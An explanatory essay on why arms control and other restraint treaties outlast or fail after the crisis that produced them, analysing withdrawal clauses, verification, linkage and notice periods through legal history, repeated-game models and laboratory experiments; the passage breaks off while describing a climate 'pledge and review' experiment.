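# Treaty design features that help restraint outlast the crisis that produced it

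## How agreements born of a crisis end, and the clauses meant to keep them alive

Treaties that limit dangerous technology tend to follow a scare. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how a run of crises and near misses in the early Cold War pushed Washington and Moscow towards nuclear limits. Negotiators finished the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Such treaties depend on restraint, a state's choice not to pursue a weapon, technology or activity that it could. Fear motivates much of that restraint at first. When the fear fades, the technology usually remains, and the parties have only the treaty's text, some habits and whatever mechanisms the negotiators built in. A treaty's durability is how long it stays in force and its parties obey it. Lawyers and political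 scientists have studied for decades which design features make treaties more durable, and the question now also arises for advanced artificial intelligence.

### Why the urgency fades

One of the few measurements of how caution fades comes from outside diplomacy. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, measured how high 1,293 settlements stood above the nearest watercourse. The settlements were founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years, they returned to roughly the old level. Fanta and colleagues infer that caution lasts as long as living witnesses do, but they acknowledge that the grandchildren may have remembered the flood and decided that living near water was worth the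 risk. The study concerns villagers choosing sites, not governments, so it offers at most a rough estimate of how long caution lasts without an institution to sustain it.

In *Mad Momentum Redux?*, Miller and Arbatov make a similar claim about nuclear weapons. In their judgement, today's leaders and military officials know too little about the arms race and the crises it provoked to appreciate the danger.

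Success also makes a treaty seem less urgent. Take the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The better such a treaty works, the less citizens see of the harm that justified it, while the military disadvantage of going without the weapon stays the same. Miller and Arbatov write that the nuclear arms control achievements of 1987–1997 "gave way to complacency", partly because of a mistaken belief that friendlier relations made limits unnecessary. In *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller recalls that governments were content to implement the treaties they had, while new thinking and new talks slowed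 or stopped.

Governments also change, and new ones inherit agreements they did not negotiate. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's decision to give up the mine ban in 2025 mainly to a changed reading of Russian strategy after the invasion of Ukraine. It also lists political shifts in Finland and the United States, along with Finnish demography and economics. Finland was responding to a new danger, and clauses meant to stop governments forgetting the original one do little in such a case.

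### Five endings

Restraint can end in at least five ways, and a clause that guards against one may do nothing about another.

- Expiry: the treaty reaches its end date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed on 5 February 2026, with little public attention, as Cyr (2026) noted.
- Lawful withdrawal: a party leaves by the treaty's own procedure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine ban, Poland last, on 20 February 2026.
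- Suspension: a party remains a member but declares that it will stop applying the treaty for a time, as Ukraine did with the mine ban in July 2025.
- Secret violation: a party stays in and cheats. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban on such weapons.
- Survival on paper only: the treaty stays in force and nobody acts on it. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, has never ended.

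Lawyers call the last of these desuetude. It can affect a single article: Miller and Arbatov argue that the nuclear powers have reneged on Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), their promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while the treaty as a whole survives. These endings can also happen in sequence, as when North Korea broke the NPT and then withdrew from it.

### The features and what each guards against

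| Feature | What it is | Ending it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | The permanent staff that runs a treaty's meetings, data and, in some treaties, inspections | Survival on paper only |
| Verification | The means by which parties check that others obey: inspections, data exchange, satellites, sensors | Secret violation, and withdrawal out of mere suspicion |
| Review conference | A meeting of all parties, at intervals the treaty sets, to assess how it is working | Survival on paper only, and withdrawal by parties with grievances |
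| Withdrawal notice | The time a treaty requires between announcing departure and being legally free of its duties | Sudden withdrawal |
| Expiry clause | A clause that ends a treaty on a fixed date unless the parties extend it | Early withdrawal, and survival on paper after the bargain has gone stale |
| Adjustment procedure | A rule that lets the parties tighten or change limits without a new ratification by each state | Survival on paper when technology outruns the limits |
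| Issue linkage | Tying compliance in one area to benefits or penalties in another, such as trade or aid | Withdrawal, suspension and violations that others can detect |
| Domestic constituency | A group inside a country (industry, agency, legislators, voters) that gains from a treaty and defends it | Withdrawal or suspension after a change of government |

Some of these involve delegation, which means giving an independent body authority to monitor, judge or enforce the agreement. That authority ranges from almost none, for a secretariat that only arranges meetings, to a good deal, for an inspectorate with its own right of entry.

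The value of a withdrawal notice period depends on response time, the time that rivals need to detect a breach or departure and match it. Three months' notice is ample if they can restore their position in two months, but it does little beyond warning them if they need three years.

The expiry clause brings about one of the five endings, but negotiators include it because some states will not promise forever. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces how this happened with the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of indefinite duration. Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely while the nuclear powers promised no disarmament of their own. They got a first term of 25 years, a right to withdraw and a conference to review the treaty's operation. These three features, all listed in the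 table, were partly a way to get reluctant states to sign. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

Under Article 40 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an amendment to a multilateral treaty binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Without an adjustment procedure to replace this default rule, each tightening of the limits can split the members into two groups with different duties.

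### What the law allows when a state wants out

The Vienna Convention's rules apply where a treaty has none of its own. Article 42 allows a party to end, leave or suspend a treaty only under that treaty's terms or under the Convention. The International Court of Justice took the same position in its judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams on the Danube, as Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* explains.

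Under the ordinary rule in Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Under Article 56, states are presumed unable to leave a treaty that is silent about exit, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that qualifies must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, shows that this wording concealed a disagreement among the drafters. Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that silent treaties last until all parties agree to end them, with exceptions such as alliances. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type, and put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. A state trying to leave a silent arms treaty would therefore start from a weak position, though practice is inconsistent. When North Korea tried to quit the main civil rights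 covenant in 1997, the UN Secretary-General refused to accept the withdrawal, and North Korea later resumed reporting. Other states have left treaties without giving twelve months' notice.

A state could hardly rely on Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, merely because the alarm that produced a treaty has faded. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state whose own breach caused the change cannot invoke the article. The Geneva lawyer Robert Kolb reports in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Vienna Convention came into force.

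The mine ban allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the notice expires must wait until the war ends. Ukraine therefore declared a suspension instead, citing Article 62. Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that the Vienna Convention does not cover armed conflict, which would make Article 62 irrelevant. Kolb thinks the war could arguably count as a fundamental change, but holds that no state can suspend a treaty by its own declaration, because Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties and hear their objections. Several parties objected. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (final report, quoted in Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*).

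The five neighbours were at peace, so they could give notice and leave. The ban on withdrawing during wartime therefore bound the one state already under attack, and it gives any state that expects a war a reason to leave while it still can. Kolb wonders whether it will also discourage states from joining such treaties.

Ordinary notice periods are more useful. All the treaty's duties continue until the withdrawal takes effect, so a government cannot lawfully announce its withdrawal one day and deploy what the treaty bans the next. Helfer points out that a departing state also remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. Under Article 68, it can revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, which leaves time for bargaining or an election.

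### The "extraordinary events" formula

Arms treaties have their own exit clause, and its wording has changed little in sixty years. It first appeared in the 1963 test ban, which is reproduced in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. A party may withdraw on three months' notice "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty" have jeopardised its country's supreme interests.

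Nielsen and Simpson attribute the vague wording to the Soviet Union's reluctance to name likely nuclear states such as China. The negotiators had particular events in mind, including a violation by another party and a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty, and the loose phrase covered such states without naming them. For the NPT, the drafters added a duty to notify the UN Security Council and to state which events the departing party had in mind. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only when others had breached the treaty or supplied nuclear weapons, while Nigeria wanted broader grounds, including frustration of the treaty's aims. The final text left the judgement to the departing state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the U.S. Department of State, repeats the formula with 90 days' notice. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, lengthens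 the notice to six months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*.

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) stress that such a clause qualifies the right to leave, because a party must first decide that such events have occurred. The legal scholar Egon Schwelb, quoted in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted that each state judges for itself but insisted that it judge in good faith. The United States used the clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which stood in the way of its planned missile defences, and North Korea used it in 2003 to leave the NPT. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, found that having to give reasons moderated neither decision, that neither set of reasons was persuasive, and that neither state suffered for leaving. But because both states left, these cases cannot show whether the clause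 ever persuaded a government to stay.

### Durability and effectiveness

An agreement is effective to the extent that it changes behaviour, and a treaty can be durable while having very little effect. The Kellogg-Briand Pact, for example, has lasted nearly a century. A treaty that forbids what nobody wanted to do will also last, but its clauses won't be the reason.

Withdrawal counts are an incomplete measure of whether agreements last. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of those agreements (3.5 per cent) had ever lost a member that way. These figures leave out agreements that expired, were violated or survived only on paper. They also don't distinguish treaties with demanding obligations from those that require nothing.

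The two qualities can also conflict. Helfer treats an exit clause as insurance that makes a state more willing to join and to accept deeper limits, because it can leave if things turn out badly. A treaty that bars exit may keep its members longer, but it may have fewer of them and weaker promises. Easy exit, however, can weaken compliance, since a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in it. Negotiators have to decide how easy to make exit, and the answer will not be the same for every technology.

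The mine ban shows how far the measures can diverge. Its durability on Russia's border has been poor, but the mines its members destroyed are still gone. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) puts full operational capability with mines at the end of 2027. On that schedule, the treaty's physical effect will outlast Finland's legal duty by almost two years.

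### The selection problem

States choose their own treaty clauses, so it is hard to tell what effect the clauses have. They may write strong provisions only where cooperation was already likely, or only where it was already in trouble.

There is some evidence for the second pattern. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a finding by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos that longer notice periods are more common in treaties that face enforcement problems, where each party is tempted to cheat. This can mislead researchers who compare treaties with and without long notice. As an invented example, suppose that long notice cuts the chance that a treaty between rivals collapses within twenty years from 40 to 30 per cent, so all rivals adopt it. Friendly states do not, and 10 per cent of their treaties collapse. Treaties with long notice then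 fail three times as often as the others, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that long notice makes collapse more likely.

A treaty's design can get credit for compliance that partly reflects which states joined. The Mine Ban Treaty is absolute and permits no reservations, and for a generation its members largely obeyed it. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and the good record is due partly to the treaty and partly to the absence of the states most attached to mines. Statistical controls for rivalry, wealth or regime type can reduce the uncertainty about how much the treaty contributed, but they cannot account for differences that the negotiators saw and the dataset does not record.

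## Theory: when restraint still pays after the danger seems smaller

Treaty records make it hard to separate a clause's effect from the reasons states had for writing it, so theorists start by assuming that governments pursue their own interests. They then work out when keeping a promise serves those interests better than breaking it. They usually do this with a repeated game, a simplified model in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's past moves.

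### A model of two rivals

Two rival states decide every quarter whether to hold back from a technology. While both hold back, each gains b per quarter from the danger avoided and the money saved. If one breaks away while the other still holds back, the breaker gains a larger amount, t, per quarter for L quarters, the response time. After that the rival has caught up, the two compete openly, and each gets 0 from then on. Governments value later gains less than present ones, so a gain next quarter counts for d times as much as the same gain now, where d is between 0 and 1.

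Holding back forever is worth b + bd + bd² and so on, which sums to b/(1 − d). Breaking away brings t for L quarters and nothing afterwards, which sums to t(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) leaves the condition:

b ≥ t(1 − d^L)

The right-hand side is the threshold that b must reach. Suppose d is 0.9 and t is 10. During the crisis, b is 6. Some years later the technology is the same, but the danger seems smaller and b is 3.

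| Response time L (quarters) | Threshold | Crisis (b = 6) | Later (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | holds | holds |
| 3 | 2.71 | holds | holds |
| 4 | 3.44 | holds | fails |
| 5 | 4.10 | holds | fails |
| 8 | 5.70 | holds | fails |
| 12 | 7.18 | fails | fails |
| No limit | 10.00 | fails | fails |

With a response time of five quarters, restraint holds during the crisis but fails later, after fear has faded. Shortening the response time to three quarters makes restraint hold in both periods, even though fear fades just as much.

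Verification works by shortening L, the rival's response time. Suppose a rival takes three quarters to discover a breach and two more to catch up, so L is five. Inspectors who find the breach within one quarter reduce L to three, and restraint survives. But inspectors cannot help the rival build a matching capability faster. If building it takes four quarters, even instant detection leaves the threshold at 3.44, and restraint still fails at b = 3. To build faster, the rival would have to keep factories or trained staff ready, which can look like preparation to break away.

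The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on d. A value of 0.9 describes a fairly impatient government, for which a gain a year away is worth about two-thirds of a gain now. At d = 0.97 the five-quarter threshold drops to 1.41, and restraint can last at b = 3 even without inspectors. Meeting the condition shows only that restraint *can* last. Open competition is possible at any value of b, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing than by falling behind.

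### Notice, linkage and groups at home

A notice requirement shortens the lead a state gains by leaving a treaty lawfully. Suppose a rival sees a departure at once but needs five quarters to catch up. If the leaver must give two quarters' notice, the rival can start when the notice arrives, and the lead shrinks from five quarters to three. The threshold falls from 4.10 to 2.71, so at b = 3 staying is worth more than leaving. Two quarters is realistic, since Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* gives six and twelve months as the most common notice periods. The calculation assumes the rival can prepare usefully while the treaty still binds it. Notice is worth less if the treaty bans preparation as well as deployment.

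A state can also ignore the notice period and break the treaty, which still gives it a five-quarter lead. At b = 3, doing so is worth about 41 in total, against 30 for staying and 28 for leaving lawfully. Notice therefore protects restraint only where a breach brings penalties that lawful exit does not. According to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), a state that follows the exit procedure avoids the treaty's own sanctions, gives its partners no right to suspend their duties in reply, and usually suffers little damage to its reputation for keeping the law. However, quitting a major organisation can do more lasting damage to that reputation than a single breach.

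Issue linkage can add to the cost of a breach. Suppose each state also receives a side benefit worth s per quarter, such as favourable trade terms, and loses it once its rival discovers a breach. A cheat keeps s for L quarters and then goes without it, so the condition becomes:

b + s·d^L ≥ t(1 − d^L)

At b = 3 and L = 5, the side benefit s must be about 1.9. Slow discovery weakens linkage because the lead lasts longer and the penalty comes later. At L = 10, s would have to be about 10, as large as the gain from the lead itself, so linkage is a poor substitute for verification when breaches are hard to detect.

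In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane imagines makers of nuts and bolts pressing their government for import quotas. The government may refuse because breaking the trade rules would hurt its efforts to open foreign markets for its semiconductors. Both products fall under the same rules, and often under the same ministry. Keohane argues that linkage across separate fields is harder because one department must give up something it values for another's benefit. A trade penalty for a weapons breach is linkage of this kind, and the model assumes that the injured state will impose it.

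Domestic groups can penalize a breach sooner than a rival can. Agreements create winners and losers inside each country, and Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) uses a game-theoretic model to show how domestic groups can enforce an agreement through their influence on elections. If such groups impose a penalty of c per quarter on a government from the moment it breaks away, c need only be about 1.1 when b = 3 and L = 5, compared with 1.9 for a trade benefit, because the penalty starts before the rival discovers the breach. This advantage disappears if the breach is also hidden from voters.

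Opponents of the treaty also have influence. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, drops the assumption that all voters gain from compliance, and concludes that the effect of democratic institutions on compliance depends on the competing groups. Duck of Minerva (2013), an international relations blog, discusses a similar objection by Stephen Chaudoin, who points to those who lose when a government complies. For a weapons treaty, these include the firms and armed services that would build and use the weapon, and their interest in it does not fade when the public becomes less afraid.

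### End dates and permanent leads

A known final date undermines restraint long before it arrives. In the last quarter of a treaty that is certain to end, nobody can punish a breach by ending cooperation, so each state gains by breaking away. Each knows this about the other and expects no restraint in that quarter, whatever it does. The quarter before then has no future cooperation to protect either, so each state gains by breaking away then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, back to the present.

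A loss of fear that everyone foresees has the same effect. If L is 5 and both governments know that b will drop from 6 to 3 in a particular quarter, they expect restraint to fail from then on. Restraint then unravels backwards from that quarter, even while fear is at its height. So a treaty that relies on the crisis mood may fail early, unless its mechanisms can also support restraint at the lower value of b.

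Uncertainty about the ending changes the result. Suppose L is three and a treaty has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing each quarter. At b = 6, restraint is worth about 41, more than the 27 that a three-quarter lead would bring, so it holds. At b = 3, restraint is worth about 21 and fails, though it would have held without the risk of lapse. An expiry clause that allows extension is closer to this case than to a certain ending. How much the clause weakens restraint depends on how likely the parties think an extension is.

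A permanent lead is the hardest case. If the rival can never catch up, L has no limit, d^L shrinks to zero and the condition becomes b ≥ t. The model assumes that a lead is worth more than mutual restraint, so restraint fails however patient the states are. Linkage could still work, because the rival only has to discover the breach, not match it. If discovery takes two quarters, s must be about 8.6 at b = 3. Few trade or aid arrangements are worth that much compared with a decisive military advantage, and a state with that advantage might be able to dictate its terms of trade anyway. The remaining hope is to catch the attempt before the lead becomes permanent, so early warning is very valuable.

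### Why agreements can outlive the fear behind them

So far b has come only from the danger avoided. Keohane argues that a working regime, the shared rules and procedures on some issue, adds benefits of its own. States with common interests often fail to agree because negotiation takes time and effort and each is unsure whether the other will keep its word. A dominant power or a sudden crisis can get them past these obstacles, as the 1973 oil shock did with the International Energy Agency. Once the regime exists, it provides information about members' conduct, brings their officials into regular contact and makes further agreements easier to reach. Keohane concludes that regimes "are easier to maintain than they are to create".

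Part of the reason is sunk cost. Suppose that building a regime costs each state 40, once. At b = 6 restraint is worth 60, so states would build the regime. At b = 3 restraint is worth only 30, so they would not. But states that have already built it compare that 30 with the 27 they could get by breaking away when L = 3, so they keep it. Keohane finds the same pattern in the economist Oliver Williamson's model of firms that collude on prices. The model has one stable point at high cooperation and another at low, and only a large change in conditions moves the firms from one to the other.

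It is uncertain how far Keohane's argument applies to arms control. His main cases are trade and money among market economies, where governments often gain by sharing information, while military rivals keep much of theirs secret. The argument also predicts only that cooperation will last longer, not that it will be permanent, and he notes that the United States eventually broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements in 1971. It fits best where a treaty creates regular work, such as data exchanges, inspections and technical disputes. A ban with no staff or meetings provides few of these benefits and has little to sustain it once the fear has gone.

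### Escape, renewal and exit

Pressure to abandon a treaty can also rise suddenly. If t jumps from 10 to 15 for as long as the lead would last, the three-quarter threshold rises from 2.71 to 4.07, and restraint at b = 3 fails. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask whether a treaty can survive such shocks by allowing temporary exceptions. In their model, two governments keep trade barriers low while the political strength of firms that want protection varies at random. Without an escape clause, the condition for cooperation matches the one above with L = 1, except that it must hold even for the worst shock. Given enough time, a severe shock is likely to end cooperation for good.

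An escape clause lets a government break the rules for one period if it openly accepts a penalty. The government then returns to compliance, and nobody retaliates. The size of the penalty matters most. If it is too low, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they never use the clause and the first severe shock destroys the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments would choose a penalty between these extremes. The treaty's institution then has to confirm only that the escaping state has borne the penalty, which is much easier than forcing it to comply.

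Their evidence from trade fits the prediction that governments use less demanding exceptions more often. Governments invoked the main escape clause of the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used its anti-dumping clause, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Later work questions some of the assumptions. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, consider governments whose partners can't observe the political pressures they face, and who can therefore exaggerate them. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* treats the pressure as partly a product of the rules, since lobbyists respond to what a treaty allows.

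Arms treaties seldom contain clauses that allow temporary suspension. Rosendorff and Milner found none in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements of the 1970s or the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the public is less involved and the military often helps to negotiate. Another reason may be the time other states need to respond. A government can lower a tariff again after a year, but a state that tests a weapon during a permitted pause keeps what it has learned and gains a lead.

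States can also make a treaty flexible by giving it a fixed term and then renegotiating it. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, and the longer they may go without an agreement. Koremenos's reply, as Rosendorff and Milner report it, is that a limited term lowers the stakes of the first bargain without weakening the incentive that future cooperation provides. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjecture more broadly that states build more flexibility into agreements when they are less certain about the future.

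Rosendorff and Milner object that renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome than using an escape clause and less likely to succeed. This objection applies especially to a treaty made in a crisis. If its term runs out after the fear has faded, the parties must renegotiate at b = 3 what they first agreed at b = 6. But limits written during a scare may fit the technology badly, and a permanent treaty could keep those limits in place. A fixed term therefore makes the most sense when the parties are unsure what to limit, and the least when they know what to limit but doubt that they will stay committed.

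The view of exit as insurance extends this reasoning to withdrawal, and Helfer adds that exit rules also affect which states join and stay. Strict rules discourage states that are not serious about complying from joining, while loose rules let members leave when their circumstances change, when they might otherwise become habitual violators. Some states leave to bargain. The United States, for example, quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and returned after each had changed in ways it wanted. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) argues that the details of such clauses, including the length of notice and any need for approval, prevent states from abusing them.

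### Agreements that last because they require little

A long-lived treaty may not restrain anyone very much, because states can keep their compliance high by signing treaties that require little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replying to Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others. The Chayeses and others had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though enforcement is rare. They concluded that breaches come mainly from vague wording, limited capacity and social or economic change, and that consultation and technical help deal with them better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. They compared it to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can keep its mistakes down by choosing easier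 music.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

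The same thing can happen between the two rivals. Suppose a deeper treaty doubles the value of a lead from 10 to 20, and makes mutual restraint worth 10 in the crisis and 5 later, compared with 6 and then 3 under the shallow treaty. With a response time of three quarters, the deep treaty's threshold is 5.42, so it holds in the crisis but fails afterwards, while the shallow treaty survives. Cutting the response time to two quarters would lower the deep treaty's threshold to 3.80, and it would survive too. States are therefore most likely to accept limits they cannot later sustain when their fear is greatest, unless they also accept faster verification or stronger penalties.

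Arms control before the end of the Cold War gives Downs and colleagues some support. The first SALT agreement roughly froze missile launchers at existing numbers, and the second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. START's 40 per cent cut in warheads looks much deeper, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and nobody knows what it would have built without the treaty. This uncertainty affects the whole argument, because judging any treaty's depth requires estimating what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues also concede that their case "fizzles" if few treaties involve a real temptation to cheat. That concession matters less for dangerous weapons, since a state that gains nothing from a lead has little reason to race.

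### When inspection reveals too much

States often refuse inspectors, even though inspections could help them respond to breaches sooner. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can arm in secret, while the other can watch it, offer it concessions, or respond by arming or attacking. Inspections make a breach more likely to be detected, but they may also expose the inspected state's bases, weaknesses and other secrets, and so improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

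Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq in the 1990s, which they say obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow its government.

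The severity of the conflict depends on what the treaty limits. Plants that produce nuclear material are large and few, and inspectors can watch them without entering many military sites. A state could hide the smaller work of turning that material into weapons at almost any base, so a ban on that step alone would need far more intrusive inspection. The gain from cheating matters too. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance less. Monitoring is also harder when the limited activity closely resembles civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines the related dilemma of states that want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

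One of Coe and Vaynman's results seems to contradict the response-time model. They find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even where one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. They reason that with perfect monitoring, a breach leaves both states where they would have been with no agreement, so the agreement reduces neither state's security and saves both the expense of racing. The slower state can offer concessions that make restraint worthwhile for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

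Which of the two arguments fits better depends on whether restraint itself makes a state slower to respond. In the response-time model, open competition is worth 0 to each side, and a state can gain a lead only while its rival is still holding back. This model fits a rival that has closed its production lines and let its engineers go because of the treaty. If the rival would have been just as slow without a treaty, Coe and Vaynman's reasoning fits better, and a long response time is a reason for larger concessions but does not prevent agreement.

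## Laboratory and survey experiments on review, linkage and withdrawal

Experimenters can assign rules at random, which nobody can do with treaties. Groups randomly given a review procedure are, on average, no more cooperative to begin with than the others, so the selection problem disappears. The drawback is that in place of governments, experiments mostly use students playing for small sums, or survey respondents reading a paragraph about an agreement they may never have heard of.

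### Repeated games in the laboratory

The two-rival model has a close laboratory counterpart in which two people repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game continues, and both players know the odds. A 90 per cent chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.9.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. It rescales the payoffs so each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses ℓ. Cooperation can be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least g/(1 + g), which is the model's condition when the response time is one round.

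With g and ℓ both at 0.5, that threshold is one in three. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many players would cooperate in the first round of a game, depending on how many games they had already played:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners respond only slightly to the prospect of future dealings. The gap between the shortest and longest expected games is 13 percentage points among beginners and grows to 61 points by the fifteenth game. Governments negotiating limits on a new technology are more like the beginners, although their officials may have learned something from other treaties.

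Many players defect even when the condition under which cooperation can be worthwhile is met. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round in settings that met the condition, against 14 per cent in settings that did not. Cooperation also depends heavily on ℓ, the loss from being cheated, which the condition does not include. Two settings had the same 87.5 per cent chance of another round and similar gains from cheating, but about 86 per cent of players cooperated where ℓ was one-third and only about a third did where ℓ was 3.5.

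Doubt about the other player explains the difference. Suppose the other player will either cooperate until betrayed or always defect. By Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of facing the cooperative type is at least 5 per cent with the small loss, or at least 35 per cent with the large loss. Fast verification should therefore not only deter cheats but also reduce the trust that a treaty needs at the start, because it limits what an honest party can lose.

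Using students as participants may matter less than it seems. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, gender or training in economics affects cooperation in games where players can benefit from cooperating. Most players who cooperated seemed to do so because they expected to gain from it later.

### Changed payoffs, known endings and false alarms

One experiment in the survey resembles a treaty after the danger that prompted it has faded. Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel let participants play with a 75 per cent chance of another round, then changed the payoffs so that steady mutual cooperation was no longer worthwhile. Cooperation fell quickly and substantially. The players' habit of cooperating did not sustain it, but they also had no inspectors, staff or shared procedures, which Keohane expects to keep a regime going. The experiment was small, and Dal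 Bó and Fréchette want more work on how robust the result is.

Laboratory results only partly support the theory that a known end date destroys cooperation from the outset. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of fixed length. But players in fixed-length games often cooperate early and stop only near the end. In one set of public-good games, where players choose how much to contribute to a common benefit, contributions were no higher under random endings, although they dropped less between the first round and the last. If governments behave similarly, an expiry clause is most dangerous in a treaty's last years.

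Several teams have tested imperfect monitoring by giving players unreliable information about each other's choices. The results are mixed:

- Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette added random noise to the signal that players received. Cooperation fell as the noise increased.
- Drew Fudenberg and colleagues reversed each player's choice, usually with a probability of one in eight. Cooperation was about as common as one would expect without such errors.
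- Aoyagi and colleagues gave players a signal that was wrong one time in ten, and found no significant change in cooperation.
- Matthew Embrey and colleagues showed players only whether a joint project had succeeded. Many cooperated at first, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating in the last round.

In Fudenberg's experiment, players often ignored a bad signal, or punished for a while and then cooperated again. A treaty can make such leniency easier by requiring consultation before any party retaliates.

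None of this is strong evidence against verification, because the experiments tested honest errors. A signal arrived after every round and no player could tamper with it. A state that hides a weapons programme can delay discovery for years, and these games did not vary how long discovery took.

### Review changes promises more than contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether peer criticism of the kind the Paris Agreement relies on changes what people do. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth 10 cents each and 15 chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given returned 5 cents to each member.

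The game also included a catastrophe that would cost every member €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and each chip beyond 50 cut the risk by two percentage points. Each of these additional €1 chips returned an average of 45 cents to the giver and €2.25 to the whole group. A player would finish with €24 if everyone gave all their chips and €14.50 if nobody gave any.

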